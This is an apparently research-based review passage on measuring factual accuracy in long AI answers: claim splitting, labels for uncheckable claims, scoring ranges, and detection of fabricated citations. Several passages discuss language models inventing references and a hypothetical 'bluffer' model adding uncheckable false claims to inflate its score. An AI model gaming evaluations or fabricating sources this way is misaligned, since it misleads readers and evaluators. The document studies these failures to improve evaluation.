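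The relationship between claims is harder to recover once an answer has been split. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had small open models check claims either whole or divided into who, what, when, where, why and how. Dividing them reduced accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop, 27.6 percentage points, was on short claims about Wikipedia topics that hardly needed dividing. Dey and Collomosse attribute the loss to judging each part without the context of the full claim. When the models compared the evidence with the full claim again before giving a verdict, they recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Even with that step, different documents can still support each part when no single event matches the whole claim.

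Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built misleading texts entirely from true statements. They had a language model list the events in each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, changed the order of the events, and had the model write a smooth new story from them. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

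They then measured how often an evaluator scored the accurate summary higher than the misleading one. *FActScore*, which checks each small fact separately, did so 50.5% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The same language model, GPT-4o mini, achieved 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once, which is still poor. GPT-4o mini is now old, and a current model might do much better with the whole text. But a better model would not fix the separate checks unless the splitter included the order of events in the small facts. Zheng and colleagues' method checks the order, and it beat the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points.

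Splitting an answer into claims can't reveal what it omits either. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave language models a reference answer and a candidate that contained only half of it. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these candidates as incomplete when it listed and checked the candidate's claims, and about 47% when it judged the candidate as a whole. It recognised 87% when it listed the reference's claims and looked for each one in the candidate. For answers that repeated a common misconception, checking the candidate's own claims worked at least as well as judging the whole. Whether to count an omission as an error is a separate choice. Zhang labelled a small sample by hand and accepted nine of the ten incomplete answers from one dataset because what they did say was correct.

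Checking each claim in an answer doesn't show what the answer leaves out. If an answer about Harle Bay never mentions an outbreak of eelgrass disease, every claim in it could be true, and annotators would have no claim about the disease to check. Splitting a reference answer into claims could expose the omission, but research questions rarely come with a reference answer.

More careful splitting might avoid some of these problems, but nobody seems to know how to guarantee it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature under which splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a truth-preserving split could lose what the original wording implies.

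### Does splitting make the verdicts more accurate?

Results conflict on whether splitting claims helps. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that breaking numerical claims into questions improved verdicts, especially for partly correct claims, apparently because it helped the system find evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance but cost two to four times as much, because each claim yielded two to four facts to check.

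One explanation, from Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, is that splitting helps more when each smaller claim comes with its own evidence. They divided 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators picked out the sentences of news coverage relevant to each. A language model then judged the original rumours. Its F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.564 without splitting and 0.627 when it received the smaller claims with their own evidence and correct labels. When it received the full set of articles for every smaller claim, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

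This result is weaker support for splitting than it appears, because the researchers told the model which smaller claims were true. Without those labels, the score fell to 0.549, slightly below the score for unsplit rumours. With labels the model predicted itself, the score was 0.596, but it varied so much between runs that this may not be a real improvement. Splitting seems to help when someone can find the right evidence for each smaller claim and judge it correctly, but annotators may not be able to do that when claims exceed their knowledge.

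The best size of claim may also depend on who does the checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that finer splitting had inconsistent effects across verifiers. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a splitter worked best with the verifier it was trained for. By analogy, one might give a marine biologist larger claims than a crowdworker. But all these accuracy results come from automatic verifiers. Akhter and colleagues list as an open question whether small claims help human fact-checkers or just give them more to keep track of.

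### Labelling the whole sentence

Huang and colleagues had annotators label each sentence of a deep research report as written, without splitting it, using the whole report to work out what the sentence meant. If any part was inconclusive or contradictory, the whole sentence received that label. This avoids splitting errors and lets people use the labels to test later verifiers that divide the text differently.

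It also suits the errors found in research writing. Huang and colleagues listed error types from real model failures, including merging separate facts into a misleading claim and neglecting qualifiers. Splitting an answer into small claims can easily hide both. The eelgrass sentence fails under their rule, which seems right, because the cause of death is what most readers would remember.

The rule penalizes long sentences. If each part of a sentence has an independent 95% chance of being supported, a sentence with five parts has only a 77% chance. A model could improve its score just by splitting its sentences, since the same eelgrass facts written as four sentences would score 75% instead of 0%. The rule also doesn't distinguish a sentence with one wrong detail from a sentence with every detail wrong. Niwa and colleagues reduce this problem for their own claims by having annotators mark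 the words that the evidence refutes, and the same method could work for sentences.

Checking longer units doesn't catch every error either. In Zheng and colleagues' test, methods that checked one sentence at a time scored between 51.6% and 56.6%, barely better than guessing. Annotators who read the full report have a better chance of noticing a misleading order, but if every sentence is true on its own, they still have no obvious sentence to mark as wrong.

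It is unclear whether people label whole sentences or small claims more accurately. Huang and colleagues tested their specialists only on whole sentences, and no other group labelled the same items split into claims. For answers made up of separate facts, such as short biographies, small claims are probably good enough, and they make errors easy to locate. For research reports, labelling the whole sentence seems safer, because a score that ignores the inference between claims can make a bad argument look well supported. Annotators can still use the small claims as a checklist if they reread the full sentence before choosing a label. Dey and Collomosse's models benefited from a similar recheck.

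Annotators still need expertise when they work from a checklist. For example, one who had confirmed every piece of the dredging claim would still have to judge whether dredging was the main cause.

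## What should an annotator record when a claim cannot be checked?

An annotator who can't tell whether dredging killed the eelgrass still has to label the claim. Most datasets have a label for claims the annotator can't verify, but they define it differently, and how researchers count these claims can change a factuality score by more than 30 percentage points.

### The labels in use

Niwa and colleagues distinguish several easily confused labels. Annotators choose NotEnoughInfo when a claim asserts a fact but the pages they have don't show whether it is true. One example in the guidelines is the claim that the baseball player Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994. Somebody may well know whether this is true, but a news site is unlikely to give the minute of his birth.

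The label "unevaluable" is for sentences that no evidence could settle. These include opinions about what a government should do, a model's remarks about its own abilities, and predictions about the consequences of hypothetical events. They also include vague comparisons, such as the claim that Japan allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for international students. If the model had given a figure of 22.2 billion yen, annotators could have checked it.

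"Irrelevant" can mean two things. Niwa and colleagues use it to describe a claim's importance, so a claim can be both irrelevant and Supported, such as a remark that fire engines are red in an answer about ambulance fees. SAFE, an automatic checker, returns "irrelevant" instead of a verdict. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, removing irrelevant claims lowered factual precision by 4 to 15 points for the training methods that produced long answers.

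Papers define "Inconclusive" just as inconsistently. Huang and colleagues use it when evidence is missing, when an inference is too weak, or when sources conflict and the conflict can't be resolved. *VeriTrail* (2025), which tests whether systems can detect statements that a set of documents doesn't support, uses it only for unresolved conflicts. It labels claims "Not Fully Supported" both when the documents refute them and when there is no evidence either way. An annotator who found nothing about the 1931 survey would label the claim "Inconclusive" under Huang and colleagues' scheme and "Not Fully Supported" under *VeriTrail*'s.

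### Why the annotator could not decide

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that "not enough information" describes a claim together with a set of evidence, not the claim alone. The survey claim deserves that label from someone with ten web pages and Supported from someone holding the chart. The label therefore means little without the reason for it, and there are at least three possible reasons:

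| Reason | Example from Harle Bay | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence exists | The eelgrass had more sugar in its roots in 1931 than it has now, but nobody measured it then | Probably nothing |
| Evidence exists, but the annotator did not find it | The survey recorded eelgrass across the inner bay, but the chart is unscanned | An archivist |
| The annotator found evidence but could not judge it | Eelgrass from cloudy water survives heatwaves less well, according to a paper about plants in tanks | A marine biologist |

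Annotators often can't tell whether evidence doesn't exist or they failed to find it, because the search fails either way. But they usually know when they have read a relevant paper and not understood what it establishes. A form could include a field for reporting that problem, along with fields for the searches they ran and the page that came closest to settling the claim.

Some claims cannot be checked because the model left out key details such as names or dates, and these deserve their own label. For example, "a survey once found eelgrass here" is hard to check because it doesn't identify the survey or give its date. In a human evaluation for *VeriFastScore* (2025), a fast automatic checker, roughly 10% of the extracted claims were unverifiable for this reason.

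All but two of Niwa and colleagues' claims came with pages to read, so most of their NotEnoughInfo labels did not come from empty searches. But the label alone doesn't show whether the annotators lacked a relevant page or had one that didn't settle the claim.

If researchers save everything an automatic checker reads, they can tell whether it lacked evidence or failed to use it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, examined 34 claims that their checker had wrongly returned as "not enough information". The checker had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The language model abstained on 15 of those, and on the other 18 it gave a verdict that the program's validation rules then overturned. For a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model's reasoning correctly concluded "refuted", but it entered "supported"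 as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

These proportions would not hold for ordinary searches, because the researchers gave the checker small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used. When it searched full collections, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The method would still work for human annotators if they recorded the pages they read.

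Mixing together the reasons a claim is undecided also makes it harder to test a verifier. Qiu and colleagues trained one on examples in which a placeholder stood in for the missing evidence. It learned to recognise the placeholder perfectly, but when given 54 claims with related but inadequate evidence, it labelled none of them undecided. Such a verifier could still get an excellent score on a benchmark whose undecided claims mostly have empty or off-topic evidence.

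A label of insufficient evidence can also be wrong. Qiu and colleagues had two people review 250 examples in which the evidence looked related to the claim but was supposed to be insufficient. In 10.8% of them, the evidence supported or refuted the claim, or the example was ambiguous or invalid.

### One set of labels, three scores

Niwa and colleagues' final labels were 929 Supported, 250 Refuted, 559 NotEnoughInfo and 175 Unevaluable. It makes sense to leave out the Unevaluable claims, since they are neither true nor false. That leaves 1,738 claims and three ways to treat the undecided ones:

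| Treatment of the 559 undecided claims | Calculation | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 929 ÷ 1,179 | 78.8% |
| Count them as unsupported | 929 ÷ 1,738 | 53.5% |
| Count them as supported | 1,488 ÷ 1,738 | 85.6% |

Even if every Supported and Refuted label is correct, the labels don't show which of the 559 undecided claims are true. The share of all claims that are true could be anywhere from 53.5%, if all 559 are false, to 85.6%, if all 559 are true.

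Using only the decided claims to estimate the rate for the whole dataset assumes that the undecided claims are true as often as the others, which might well be wrong. If the undecided claims were true at the 57% rate from *FactBench*, about 72% of all Niwa and colleagues' claims would be true.

Excluding NotEnoughInfo claims can also make the least checkable material look the most accurate. Among the claims that were irrelevant to the question, annotators labelled 54 Supported, 8 Refuted and 74 NotEnoughInfo. With the NotEnoughInfo claims excluded, 87% of the irrelevant claims were Supported, compared with 78% of the claims that answered the question directly. With them included, the figures fall to 40% for irrelevant claims and 54% for direct ones.

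### When annotators disagree about whether they know

Under Niwa and colleagues' rule, one Supported or Refuted label overrides two NotEnoughInfo labels. This is risky when the other two annotators read the deciding passage and found it too weak, because the least cautious annotator then determines the final label. Suppose two annotators decide that a tank experiment can't show what happens on a real seabed, and a third labels the heatwave claim Supported. The final label is Supported, even though the first two may have understood the paper better.

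If each annotator has an independent 5% chance of a misreading, going from three annotators to five raises the chance of a wrong override from 14% to 23%. The rule also discards the Unevaluable label unless all three annotators choose it, so one person who finds a page about scholarship budgets could cause "a large budget" to be labeled Supported.

A better response is to find out why the annotators disagreed. The AVeriTeC guidelines from Schlichtkrull and colleagues cover cases where one annotator reaches a verdict and the next chooses "Not Enough Evidence". The earlier annotator may have forgotten to record some evidence, relied on something that appeared only in the fact-checking article, or overestimated the evidence. Whoever resolves the dispute must try to add evidence before settling on "Not Enough Evidence". This takes more effort than an automatic rule, but it treats the disagreement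 as a sign that the evidence needs improving.

*VeriTrail* used the majority label for 81% of claims and an author's label for the rest, partly because some claims needed evidence beyond the nine or ten articles the annotators had received. The author's labels may well have corrected mistakes, but they depend on one person's judgement.

These disputes are common. In *AmbiFC* (2021), a dataset of ambiguous claims, annotators split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 tasks and between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778. They split between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248. People apparently agree more easily on which way the evidence points than on whether it is strong enough.

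*HoVer* (2020), whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, includes the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The evidence describes a film by an English director. This looks like a contradiction, but Bale could have made another film that year, so the right label is "not enough info". When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority's. *HoVer* groups contradicted claims and those without enough information as "not supported".

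### Removing or merging the label

Dropping the undecided label makes the data tidier. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about each claim. Two language models labelled the claims, and people checked a sample. At first, annotators could choose "neutral" when information was ambiguous or irrelevant to the question. They rarely did, but the label caused most disagreements, so the researchers removed it and had every claim relabelled as correct or incorrect.

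They then kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it, which reduced the dataset from 34,145 claims to 20,751. Longer answers were more likely to contain a disagreement. By the researchers' counts, the discarded answers averaged about 8.5 claims and the kept answers 4.3. Kappa between the two human annotators was 0.797 on a sample taken before this filtering and 0.922 on one taken after. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the benchmark now covers easier material. Even after filtering, the remaining disagreements often involved claims that the Wikipedia page did not cover.

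Huang and colleagues keep three labels in their data but merge Inconclusive and Contradictory into "Unsupported" when they score verifiers. This avoids arguments over the boundary between the two, and it suits a reader who only wants to know which claims are safe to rely on. But it gives a verifier full credit for rejecting a false claim even if it found no evidence against it. Huang and colleagues observe that verifiers reading only short search excerpts often default to Unsupported when their search fails. Merging the labels also hides how serious the problems are. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the DeepFact test set were unsupported, but that figure doesn't separate false claims from unproven ones.

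The same researchers treated undecided claims differently when they tested their verifier on other datasets. They excluded SciFact's "NoInfo" claims. For Factcheck-Bench, they excluded "not supported" claims and counted "partially supported" ones as true. They had practical reasons, such as following earlier work, but as a result the accuracy figures for the three datasets don't measure quite the same thing.

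### What each rule rewards

Three hypothetical models answer the same question. Each makes ten claims that annotators can check, eight of which are true. Two of the models, a specialist and a bluffer, each add ten claims that nobody can check. The specialist's added claims are all true, and the bluffer's are all false.

| Model | Claims actually true | Score excluding undecided claims | Score counting them as errors |
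|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 of 10 (80%) | 80% | 80% |
| Specialist | 18 of 20 (90%) | 80% | 40% |
| Bluffer | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% | 40% |

Excluding undecided claims lets the bluffer invent things without penalty. It could even raise its score by replacing its two refuted claims with false ones too obscure to check. Counting undecided claims as errors prevents this but penalizes the specialist equally. No scoring rule can separate these two models, because the annotators gave them identical labels.

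Training can turn such scores into incentives. A method called KnowRL gives a model 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 1 for declining to answer. If p is the chance that the grader marks an answer correct, answering is worthwhile only when

2p − (1 − p) > 1, which means p > 2/3

KnowRL uses questions with known answers. If a developer applied the same rewards to claims and counted undecided ones as incorrect, the model would learn to make claims that are easy to confirm. A model that was 95% sure of its claim about the 1931 survey would do better to leave it out if annotators had only a one in ten chance of finding the chart.

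Excluding uncheckable claims from a model's score can inflate it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that a released KnowRL model declined to answer most questions in SimpleQA, and that leaving refusals out of the calculation automatically raised its score. Refusing is more honest than bluffing, but either can raise a score that ignores whatever annotators could not mark.

### Reporting a range

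Researchers can avoid choosing between these rules by reporting both ends of the range:

lower bound = supported ÷ (supported + refuted + undecided)

upper bound = (supported + undecided) ÷ (supported + refuted + undecided)

The plain model would score 80%, while the specialist and the bluffer would each score between 40% and 90%. The wide range correctly reflects how little the annotators know about the last two. For Niwa and colleagues' claims, the range is 53.5% to 85.6%. This range doesn't account for the small number of questions or for mistaken labels, including any Supported labels given only because no page mentioned an event. Even the lower bound could therefore be too high.

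A range 32 points wide may be too wide to rank models, but a single figure would only hide that uncertainty. Developers could also exploit a ranking based on only one end of the range. Using the lower bound would discourage specialist claims, and using the upper bound would encourage bluffing. It would help to report the number of supported claims as well, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) does, because bluffing can't increase that number.

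Researchers can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the undecided claims more thoroughly. Suppose specialists with library access and plenty of time settled 60 of the 559 and found that 45 were true. The estimate for the whole dataset would be about 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 81%. If the specialists could not settle some of the sample, the researchers would have to count those claims as false for the lower bound and true for the upper bound, so the range would stay wider.

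## How can a checker tell whether a cited work exists?

Specialists with plenty of time are scarce, so it helps to know which parts of a difficult claim someone else can check. Suppose the model supports its claim about eelgrass and heatwaves with this reference (invented, like the rest of the example):

> Lindqvist, M., Okafor, T. and Reyes, P. (2021). Carbohydrate reserves and heat survival in shaded eelgrass. Journal of Seagrass Biology, 14, 201–215.

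Almost anyone can find out whether the paper exists by comparing a title, three names and a few numbers with a library record. If the paper doesn't exist, the claim may still be true, but the model has given no evidence for it. If the paper does exist, it still takes a marine biologist to judge whether it justifies the claim.

### How often do models invent references?

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They searched for all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Both models invented book chapters most often, at 70% of those they cited.

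Later models still invent references when they work from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Between 10.2% and 98.4% of the responses were fabricated, depending on the model, and the figure for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate. It declined 52% of the requests, and 21% of the references it gave were fabricated. The test was harsh because the prompt required a reference and 50 of the passages had been published with a fabricated one.

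In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, mostly from 2025, for computer science references. They found that turning on search had no consistent effect on the share that were invalid, even though search should help by letting a model copy a real record. That share ranged from 14% to 95% across the models. It was higher for recent work, with 99% of references dated 2025 invalid, compared with 28% of those dated 2000.

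Models also seem to invent more references on obscure topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Annotators are also less likely to notice an odd reference on an obscure topic. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers from 2025 in four large collections contain about 147,000 invented references.

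### The procedure

The quickest step is to look up the reference's identifier, usually a DOI (a permanent code that a publisher registers for a work) or a PubMed number. The checker has to read the record it leads to, because a working link is weak evidence that the cited work exists. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of its invented references, and 21 of these led to real but unrelated papers. A missing DOI isn't suspicious in itself. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for reference verifiers, includes a DOI for only 46% of its real references.

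Next, the checker searches for the title in several databases, since none is complete. According to Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, Crossref is strong on works with DOIs but may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Semantic Scholar covers computer science and biomedicine well, and OpenAlex combines many sources but has records of uneven quality. Programs often compare titles by counting the single-character changes that turn one into the other:

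similarity = 1 − (changes ÷ length of the longer title)

Xu and colleagues accept a title as a match if its similarity score is above 0.9. "Attention Is All You Want" scores 0.84 against the real title, which ends in "Need", so it fails. But if the model had written "warmed eelgrass" instead of "shaded eelgrass", the title would score 0.93 and pass, even though it describes a different experiment. A person should therefore read the near matches, as Topaz and colleagues did.

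The checker then compares the authors, journal and year with the record. Author lists are particularly revealing. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier on 100 references that others had already confirmed as fabricated. Many of the titles closely resembled real ones, but the authors rarely matched. The verifier was most confident about 66 of the references and could read the author lists for 47 of those. For 45 of the 47, fewer than a third of the listed authors appeared on the closest real paper.

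A checker should compare the whole author list with the real paper's. When the models that Topaz and colleagues tested cited a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the right journal 97% of the time and the right year 96% of the time, but a correct author list only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, they had usually got the first author right and invented the rest. A checker who only looked for a paper by "Lindqvist, 2021" would miss the invented names. Since these papers were real, wrong authors don't prove that a cited paper is invented.

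Combining these comparisons into one score can hide a mismatch in one of them. The verifier that Neralla and colleagues tested gives the title 60% of the weight, the authors 25% and the journal 15%. A real title with invented authors and the right journal would score 75 out of 100, which the program labels "partial". If the program couldn't read the authors at all, it would use the title score in their place, and the same reference would score 100. The verifier flagged 94 of the 100 fabrications, 28 of them only as "partial". But the test included no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have caught all 100.

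If the databases have no match, the checker searches the wider web, which often turns up reports, software and other sources the databases don't cover. The most useful page may be the journal's own table of contents. A failed search usually proves little, but a table of contents lists every paper in an issue, so it can show that a cited paper is not there. Walters and Wilder made this check for every work that seemed to be invented. Finding the reference in another paper's bibliography is much weaker evidence that the work exists. Xu and colleagues describe one wrongly titled reference that appeared in 16 conference papers and had 220 citations on Google Scholar.

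A person then checks whatever remains. Xu and colleagues ran their program on 2.2 million references, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these and found that 1,301 were real works, 490 were non-academic sources such as websites, and only 739 (29%) were invalid. The team also checked 400 references that the program had passed and found no invalid ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the rate of invalid references among those passed could still be as high as about 0.7%, and at that rate the program would have missed about 16,000.

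Even human checkers can't always tell whether a cited work exists. One paper on detecting tampered computer chips appears only in other papers' reference lists, and its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. Xu and colleagues suspect that such references may point to internal or restricted documents, but they count them as untraceable. The harbour board's unscanned 1931 survey could easily be counted as untraceable too, since it has no DOI, database entry or web page. When a search fails like this, "not found" is a more accurate label than "fabricated".

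### Which step catches which fabrication?

Kim and colleagues classified 72 faulty references from three audits of published papers. The table covers 58 of them. Of the other 14, ten had DOIs that did not resolve, and four named the wrong journal or conference.

| Type | Eelgrass example | What exposes it | Cases among the 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented work | Every detail is plausible, but there is no such paper | Title search, then the journal's table of contents | 40 |
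| Real authors, invented title | Real ecologists, but a paper they never wrote | Title search | 8 |
| Near-miss title | "Warmed eelgrass" for "shaded eelgrass" | Word-by-word comparison with the closest record | 5 |
| Swapped authors | The right title with another paper's authors | Comparison of the full author list | 3 |
| Real identifier from another work | The DOI leads to a paper on orthodontics | Reading the record behind the DOI | 2 |

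Most of these references were invented, and a title search should catch them. Language models working from memory also catch many invented references, but they do worse when the error is small. In a larger test, GPT-5.1 flagged 93% of the invented works, but only 58% of the near-miss titles and 45% of the swapped authors. This makes sense because an invented paper may sound slightly wrong, while a swapped author list can look plausible to anyone who doesn't know the real one. The program bibtex-updater, which looks up the records, flagged 100% of the invented works, 89% of the near-miss titles and 98% of the swapped authors.

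### How many flags are correct?

Kim and colleagues released the larger test, HALLMARK, in July 2026 and later revised it. It contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are real and 1,490 have one of 14 types of error. The real ones come mostly from machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the faulty ones by altering real references or having a language model write fictional ones, and took 108 from documented incidents.

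They measured the detection rate, which is the share of faulty references that a verifier flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of real references that it wrongly flags. Someone using the verifier also needs to know its flag precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This depends on how common faulty references are. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the share of references that are faulty, then

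flag precision = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a conference receives papers with 1,000 references in total, and 20 of these (2%) are fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro detects 47.6% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 5.0% of real ones. It would catch about 10 of the 20 fabrications and flag 49 of the 980 real references, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 detects 91.1% of fabricated references but wrongly flags 70.2% of real ones. It would catch 18 fabrications and flag 688 real references, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct, compared with 2% for flagging references at random.

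| Verifier | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flag precision if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
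| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

The 2% figure is a rough estimate for conference papers, where the true rate may be much lower. The rate could be far higher in answers that a model writes from memory. If 35% of the references were fabricated, as in Topaz and colleagues' test of 2026 models, flag precision would be about 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A verifier that is nearly useless for screening conference papers could therefore still be useful for checking a chatbot's reading list.

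The rates aren't very stable. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. On a smaller sample, shorter instructions cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58% to 21%, but the model also caught fewer fabrications. The models' ranking changed much less than their rates did.

Models without search are especially unreliable on new papers. Kim and colleagues gave eleven such models real biomedical references dated 2026, and every model wrongly flagged about 95% or more. In 89% of these false alarms, the model's output gave the date as a reason, for instance that 2026 was in the future. Newer models will recognise papers from 2026 but may well have the same problem with papers published after their own training.

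### Why database lookups raised false alarms

Kim and colleagues found that models falsely flagged references more often when they could make up to five lookups per reference. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8% when it could search Crossref, OpenAlex and other databases. Sonnet 4.6's rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater as a tool.

The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. But every database is incomplete, and they don't all lack the same papers. If three databases each lacked a random third of real papers, about 70% of those papers would be missing from at least one database, but only about 4% from all three.

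To isolate this effect, the researchers searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every reference in the main test set with a simple title-matching program. They then applied three rules to the same search results:

| Rule for flagging a reference | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
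| None of the three has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Flagging a reference only when none of the three databases had a match cut false alarms by a factor of about 15, but it missed three-quarters of the faulty references, because a real title with the wrong authors still produces a match. A better rule is to flag a reference if no database has it or if the matching record contradicts it. bibtex-updater works roughly like this, which helps explain its detection rate of 82.0% and false positive rate of 5.1%.

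A lookup can also fail for technical reasons, as when Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key during the tests. A verifier that treats such an error as "no record found" will report real papers as invented whenever a database is down.

### Checking in two stages

The most accurate system in the table runs bibtex-updater first and uses a language model only for the references that bibtex-updater leaves undecided. Of the 1,119 references in the main test set, bibtex-updater accepted 498, flagged 384 and left 237 for the model. The model therefore couldn't raise false alarms about the 498 accepted references, which already had matching records.

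This result probably overstates how well the system performs. One of the researchers wrote bibtex-updater, and its development overlapped with the benchmark's, so the error types partly match the checks the tool performs. Kim and colleagues therefore leave bibtex-updater and the two-stage systems out of their ranking and call the results an upper bound.

The researchers also made the task easier by keeping only real references whose titles they could find in at least two databases. As a result, a reference that bibtex-updater couldn't confirm was nearly always faulty. Sonnet 4.6 cleared two of the 237 references passed to it and left 84 undecided, which the researchers counted as flags. Flagging all 237 without using a language model would have given almost the same result. A set that included harbour surveys and government reports would be a much harder test.

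Sonnet 4.6 was more useful on biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, where bibtex-updater couldn't classify 71% of the real references, partly because its rules suit machine learning papers. Sonnet 4.6 accepted most of those as real. The combined system caught 97.5% of the faulty references, but its false positive rate was 18.9%, about five times the rate on the machine learning papers.

### Other benchmarks and tools

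Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a larger benchmark, with 6,475 real references and 2,967 that they label fake. They made 2,500 of the fakes by changing titles, authors or other details, and found the other 467 in papers and preprints. A commercial detector, GPTZero, caught 72% of each group. They take this as evidence that the artificial errors resemble natural ones, but the evidence is weak, because a single detector could catch the same share of two quite different sets of errors. Their own verifier divides the work among five programs, which extract the reference, check a store of earlier results, search the web, search scholarly databases and give a verdict.

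CheckIfExist is a free web tool that searches Crossref first, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if the match is poor or something looks wrong. It returns a corrected reference. Abbonato reports no test of its accuracy. Once the tool has consulted all three databases, its published algorithm treats an author as suspect unless all three list that person. This rule seems to have the same problem as the models' lookups, because one incomplete record could make a real author seem invented.

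### When is a wrong detail a fabrication?

If the eelgrass paper exists but appeared in a different journal, Walters and Wilder would call this a citation error, but Shi and colleagues would label the reference fake. Their rule requires every core field to be consistent with the record, with allowances for differences such as name formats and preprint versions.

The definition of fabrication can greatly change the results. Topaz and colleagues call a reference fabricated only if they can't find its title, and by that standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13% of the time. But only 20% of its responses were correct in every field they checked, so counting any error as a failure would put its failure rate at nearly 80%.

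Conferences also disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference, according to the comparison by Kim and colleagues. The 2026 instructions for ICML, a machine learning conference, count a reference as hallucinated only if no document has a remotely similar title. They explicitly exclude a wrong venue or a swapped author list. ICLR, another machine learning conference, described flagged references as ones that didn't exist or had "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, a conference on language technology, listed hallucinated references as grounds for rejecting a paper without review but did not define them.

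In four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the reference describes a real work inaccurately. These types make up 27% of the faulty references in a second test set. Kim and colleagues rescored 20 systems on that set, counting any flag on these references as a false positive, and 16 systems changed rank. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the best two-stage system fell from 0.94 to 0.67, while bibtex-updater fell only from 0.74 to 0.69 and moved into first place.

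The disputed share may be larger than 27%. Kim and colleagues treat the other ten types as works that don't exist, but they made some of them by changing one field of a real reference, such as by giving it a dead DOI or a future year. Some of the near-miss titles differ from the real ones only by a hyphen or a British spelling. A reader could still easily find the real papers from these references.

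A checker can avoid much of this dispute by recording which fields of a citation are wrong instead of labeling the citation "real" or "fake". A conference that wants to penalize invented citations can then count only the works that nobody could find, and a copy editor can correct the other errors. An annotator who needs to read the eelgrass paper can ignore the wrong journal name if the title or DOI still leads to the paper.

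## How often do fabricated references get past expert reviewers?

Anyone who looks up a reference can usually tell whether the work exists, but an expert reading a paper for other reasons may never look it up. Peer reviewers, for example, know the field and have the reference list, but they are rarely asked to check that each work exists.

Most studies count the fabricated references in published papers. These counts show that reviewers miss some, but they don't show what share reviewers miss, because that also depends on how many fabricated references authors submit. If 1% of published papers contain a fabricated reference, reviewers could have missed nearly all of those submitted or caught nine out of ten.

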